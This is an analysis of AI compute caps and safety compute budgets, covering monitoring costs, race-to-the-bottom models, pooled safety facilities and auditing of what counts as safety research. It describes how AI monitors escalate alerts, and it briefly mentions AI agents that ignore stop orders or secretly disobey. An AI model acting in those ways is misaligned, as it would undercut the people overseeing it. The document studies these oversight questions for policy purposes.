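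OpenAI has since said that it promised the compute to AI safety in general over several years, not to that team. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune the company had never settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have become a small part of its total. The promise was for 20% of its compute "to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100e at the end of that year. 20% of that is roughly 21,000 H100e, which is 1.2% of what it used two years later. The promise may have covered more if OpenAI had already signed contracts for chips it had not yet received. A safety budget, like a cap, needs to be a percentage of a current total.

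Some researchers want much larger safety budgets. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A developer at the 10% cap would have 1.6 million H100e. If it used half of that for research and development, a third of that half would be about 267,000 H100e.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement also gives a 20% figure, but for monitoring its models while they work. Classifiers read a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

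OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though the overhead varies a lot between jobs. The company says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

In September, analysts at the bank Barclays extended that figure to the whole industry. Wallstreetcn reports their calculation for 2027:

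| Item | Cost in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Training, including pretraining | $132 billion |
| Inference | $114 billion |
| Total before monitoring | $246 billion |
| Post-training and inference that need monitoring | About $219 billion |
| Monitoring, at 20% of that | About $44 billion |

The extra $44 billion is 18% of the total. The share is below 20% because the analysts assumed that pretraining needs no monitoring. They expected the cost to reach $76 billion in 2028.

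This is probably an overestimate. Barclays assumed that nearly all models in 2027 will be powerful enough to need monitoring, and that developers will monitor all their inference. OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For other inference, it required monitoring only when its more powerful Astra model used tools. Barclays also applied the 20% to all post-training compute, while OpenAI's figure covers only inference. Reinforcement learning uses some compute for inference, when the model produces answers, and more to adjust the model afterward. If monitoring applied to only half of the $219 billion, it would add about 9% to the total cost.

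Still, monitoring may need much more compute than safety research. At Barclays' rate, a developer with 1.6 million H100e would use about 240,000 of them for monitoring, five times the 48,000 estimated for Anthropic's safety work. A cap makes chips scarcer, so a developer that has to add monitoring may take the compute from research. The cap does not increase the share of compute that monitoring needs, though, since a developer that runs fewer models has less to monitor.

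### Does safety need one very large company?

Opponents of a cap make a serious argument that safety needs concentrated compute. The most dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so nobody can study it until those models are built. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it and how well they can look inside it. A careful developer might want to train its best model several times, changing one thing each time. If AI agents take over most safety research, a company with more chips will have more researchers, which could be vital if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly. Splitting the compute among five smaller companies might leave none of them able to do this work.

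A 10% cap would not have stopped anyone from building frontier models at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have had to give up 8% of its compute, and Anthropic was already a leading developer with compute well below the cap. The allowance would grow with the world's compute, so developers could train and study larger models over time.

Repeating full-scale training is a stronger reason to want more compute. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, a developer with 1.6 million H100e could finish it in 18 days using every chip it had, but 16,000 H100e would take about five years. Training five versions would occupy all the developer's chips for three months. Doubling its compute would halve that time.

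Researchers can avoid some of this computation by starting from a saved copy of a partly trained model. Repeating only the last 2% of that run would take 16,000 H100e about 36 days. This works for testing changes made late in training, but not changes to what the model reads at the start. Smaller runs can also help a developer decide whether a large one is safe. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment.

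For research that can be divided among many agents, the question is how much each extra chip adds. Nobody has measured this, but Gan's model gives one possible answer. It assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

*y* = ½ + ½√(*s*/*s*₀)

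Here *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety, *s*₀ is its starting share of 5%, and *y* is the speed of learning relative to its starting speed. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about 20%, and halving it to 2.5% slows learning by about 15%.

Applying the same formula to amounts of compute shows what a 10% cap might have done to OpenAI. The company would have had to give up about 143,000 H100e, or 8% of its compute. If it had cut every activity by 8%, its safety learning would have slowed by only 2%. But a 5% safety budget would have been only about 87,000 H100e, so OpenAI could have cut all of it and still have needed to cut something else. Safety learning would then have slowed by half. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but on any similar assumptions, what the company chooses to cut matters more than the size of the cut.

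Gan's main model covers one company, so it doesn't show whether five companies would learn more than one would. If all five ran the same experiments in secret, splitting up the compute would waste most of it. If they worked on different problems and shared the results, they might learn more than one large company, especially if that company would have pursued only a few ideas.

The case for concentration also depends on a larger company spending its extra compute on safety. OpenAI's history gives little reason to rely on that. In 2024, its compute nearly quadrupled, and it disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute. The table shows how much the share of compute spent on safety matters compared with the size of the company.

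| Cap on use | Total compute at the cap (H100e) | Safety at 1% (H100e) | Safety at 6% (H100e) | Safety at 20% (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 192,000 | 640,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 96,000 | 320,000 |
| 5% | 800,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 | 160,000 |
| 1% | 160,000 | 1,600 | 9,600 | 32,000 |

A company at a 5% cap that uses 6% of its compute for safety has three times as much for that work as a company at a 10% cap that uses 1%. But a cap as low as 1% would hobble research on frontier models, whatever share of its compute a developer gave to safety. The developer would need six months and all its chips to train one model with 10²⁷ operations, and could hardly spare the compute to train a second version for comparison.

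## Protecting safety work when compute is split among more developers

A compute cap could leave every developer enough chips for safety research and still make AI more dangerous. If the cap narrows the gap in capabilities between rival companies, each may cut corners on safety for fear of losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the best-known model of this danger.

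### Why more rivals can mean less caution

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

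In the model, a team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out assumes that a disaster harms all teams equally. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

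Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that cuts its safety a little raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. It also raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, but with *n* teams those are only one race in *n*. A team with more rivals therefore has less to lose by cutting safety. The teams end up at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

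The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk because they rarely win and have little to lose. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, but it is less careful when its lead is small. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

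The table shows the risk of disaster from these formulas when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the right value of *μ* for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts, but comparing them is still useful. Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous, while adding a sixth makes it only slightly more so. Five developers were already using over 600,000 H100e each at the end of 2025, so a 10% cap that helped a sixth to catch up would cause the smaller of these two increases in danger.

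The effect on leads is more worrying, because a cap is meant to shrink them. If two teams know each other's capabilities, lowering *μ* from 2 to 1 halves the typical gap between them and raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

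Enmity between developers is easier to change than the number of teams. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains something if Anthropic wins. A cap that pushed cloud companies to sell such stakes could increase enmity.

### What the race leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. A joint pause is more likely if safety research advances faster, the danger is greater or the firms care more about the future. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pausing can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Evenly matched firms therefore won't necessarily race, although a pause would be harder to arrange among six developers than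 between two.

The two approaches also differ on secrecy. Publishing each company's share of compute would help rivals judge how close they are, which is usually harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slowdown. Developers already learn a lot from one another's released models, so publishing rounded compute shares would probably do little harm.

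*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry spends more of a fixed pool of resources on speed when more firms divide it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests a benefit of a cap that could offset this effect. If developers become reckless mainly when they are losing, a cap that keeps them closer together could make those behind more careful.

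None of this measures how real companies would respond to a cap, but the models give a good reason to pair a cap with safety rules that apply to every developer, so that nobody gains by being the least careful.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if, instead of splitting up compute, Western countries merged their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

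A single project would have no Western rival. If it combined everyone's chips, it might also get far enough ahead of China to pause when its AI became dangerous. It would have fewer systems to secure than several companies would, and would probably have the government's best defences.

Each of these advantages could disappear. China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the merged Western project. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would struggle to order a pause. The project would also attract more serious attempts to steal its models, perhaps before its defences were ready.

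Competing projects can check one another because their staff have the expertise to recognise a rival's malpractice and a reason to expose it. Projects may publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Competition also gives the public better access to advanced AI, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. A government could write checks and balances into that project's charter, but Forethought doubts that these would still constrain it once it became very powerful.

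Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether one merged project or several separate ones would be better, and leans against a merger because of the danger of concentrated power. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on regulators being able to restrain a race among several companies. Forethought also compares one project with several, while a cap would usually make several existing developers more equal. Those developers already check one another, so a cap would add little mutual checking, and it could leave the leader with less room to pause.

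However, a cap limits how much a developer can lose by being cautious. If OpenAI paused for three months, its rivals could keep improving their models, but none of them could use that time to get half the world's compute.

### Four ways to protect safety compute

A law could exempt safety research from the cap, require each developer to do a certain amount of it, create a shared facility, or pay for public compute. Each option requires someone to decide which work counts as safety research.

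| Rule | Who decides what counts | How ordinary work could pass as safety | What would alert an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the cap | The regulator | A company relabels normal training so that it can hold more chips | Models trained on "safety" chips appear in products |
| Required share in each company | The company, using a definition in the law | It counts work it would have done anyway, or repeats pointless tests | Product teams requested the work, or the tests revealed nothing new |
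| Pooled facility | A board that includes outsiders | A member proposes research that mainly improves its own models | The member withholds results or takes trained models away |
| Public compute with model access | A public agency | A researcher wins time for a safety project, then builds a better model | The jobs don't match the approved proposal |

**An exemption** gives companies the strongest reason to cheat, because each chip they relabel as safety compute lets them own another. At the end of 2025, a developer at a 10% cap could have owned 1.6 million H100e. If it had persuaded the regulator that a fifth of its fleet was for safety, it could have owned 2 million. With a third, it could have owned 2.4 million, 50% more than the cap was meant to allow.

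Chips exempted for safety research would be just as useful for a secret training run or a coup, and the company could switch them to either use in a day. Most known safety experiments would fit easily under a 5% or 10% cap, so an exemption would do little to help safety research and would create a large loophole.

**A required share** of compute for safety work leaves the cap intact. If the law required 10%, a developer with 1.6 million H100e would have to use 160,000 for safety. A developer could label other work as safety to avoid diverting chips it already had, but this would not let it own more chips.

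Such a rule also addresses the race directly. In the table above, when there are five teams with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a law made all of them choose 0.7, the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 30%. The most capable team would still win, because everyone would slow down equally.

The compute a company spends on safety research is a poor measure of its precautions, since the company can study a danger thoroughly and release the model anyway. A developer could also meet a quota wastefully, by running one test a million times when it learns nothing after the first thousand. Letting companies meet part of the requirement by giving compute to independent researchers would help, because the researchers would choose the experiments and have no reason to waste their time.

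### Is instruction-following safety research?

Training a model to follow instructions better is hard to classify. An AI agent that ignores an order to stop is dangerous, so the training could count as safety work. But customers will pay more for an agent that does what they ask, and a more obedient model is more useful to criminals.

Asking about the company's purpose would not settle whether a training run counts as safety research. *The Checklist*, an essay by a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends on access to frontier technology, and that it could lose most of its chance to contribute if it botched a pretraining run. The argument may be sincere and even correct, but it would let a company count its largest training run as safety research.

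It is better to divide the work into parts and ask what each one produces. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100e for a month to improve instruction-following and claims all of that compute toward its safety requirement.

| Part of the work | H100e | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the model for completing office and coding tasks exactly as asked | 8,000 | No, because the developer needs this to sell the product |
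| Training it to stop when told and to respect limits, such as a ban on deleting files | 1,000 | Only if the developer registers a safety question in advance and shares the answer |
| Testing whether it secretly disobeys, or obeys harmful orders | 700 | Yes |
| Training a comparison model to find out what caused any change | 300 | Yes, if the developer doesn't release it |

The developer would get credit for 1,000 to 2,000 H100e. An auditor could check who requested each job, which results the team tracked and whether the trained model went into a product. The safety label would be hard to believe if the team stopped training when customers' ratings levelled off, without looking at the tests for disobedience.

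This definition would exclude some work that makes models safer. That does little harm, because a company will usually do that work anyway to improve its product, and counting it would let the company meet the requirement without doing anything extra. The greater danger is that developers neglect new ways of training safer models in favour of tests, which are easier to certify. Giving credit for registered experiments reduces that danger.

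### A shared facility

A pooled facility could hold chips in addition to what its members' caps allow and run only safety research. With 2% of the world's operating compute, it would have had 320,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than three times what a developer at a 10% cap would have for safety if it used 6% of its compute that way. The facility could repeat large experiments that no single company wanted to pay for, and all the members would get the results.

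Sharing the results also discourages cheating, since a company gains little from disguising capability research if its rivals can read the findings. Companies might still want antitrust guidance before agreeing to this.

The facility could train a 10²⁷-operation model in about three months, so the law should forbid it to sell models or let members take them away. It would also need a size limit, or members could lobby to expand it until it became the single project that Forethought fears. Forethought's warning about security applies too, because developers would have to bring their most valuable models to the same place. Researchers who need access to a model's internals could instead run their tools at the developer's site.

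### Public compute and access to models

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource to connect researchers to computing power, data and software. The resource would include a free tier, and an office at the National Science Foundation would review applications from universities, nonprofits, government agencies and some small businesses. A House committee approved its own version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

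The Senate bill would do less for safety research than its supporters suggest. Senator Todd Young's office said in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) that the bill would focus on safety, reliability and trustworthiness. But the bill's two stated purposes are to advance AI research and develop workforce skills, and it reserves no compute for safety. It lists models among the resources on offer but does not require any developer to supply one.

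Safety testers are often shorter of access to models than of chips. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before its release in September 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. With more chips, the institute could have run more tests that week, but its staff would have had no more time to investigate a strange result.

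Outsiders can also have plenty of time with a model but too little access to it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning and test a "railfree" version. But it did both through OpenAI's remote interface, which doesn't give enough access for research on a model's internal activity. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published.

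A cap law could require every developer above the screen to give approved researchers a minimum period of access, including supervised access to internals. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft, may be a suitable place for this requirement. It combines the research resource with rules for frontier AI and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House panel had advanced a separate bill to put the center into law.

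### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to check that work labeled as safety research really is safety research, and outside evaluators now have some of the access they need to do it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November.

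Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has since shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is good evidence of METR's independent judgement, but it does not answer Gyges's point about authority.

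Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also proposed a law requiring evaluators without financial ties to the developer, with a system to rate and assign them so that companies cannot choose the most lenient.

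If developers must devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, the regulator should assign the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers above the screen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute information as commercially sensitive, so the law would have to guarantee the evaluator access to job logs. The public could see only each company's safety percentage and whether the evaluator accepted it.

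The evaluator could check a random sample of jobs, as in a site inspection, instead of reading every log. If each job's chance of being chosen were proportional to its compute, a sample of 60 would usually expose mislabelling of 5% of the claimed compute, and a sample of about 300 would usually expose mislabelling of 1%. A team the size of METR's could review 300 jobs in eleven weeks if each person handled about eleven a week. That pace is feasible as long as most jobs are easier to classify than instruction-following work.
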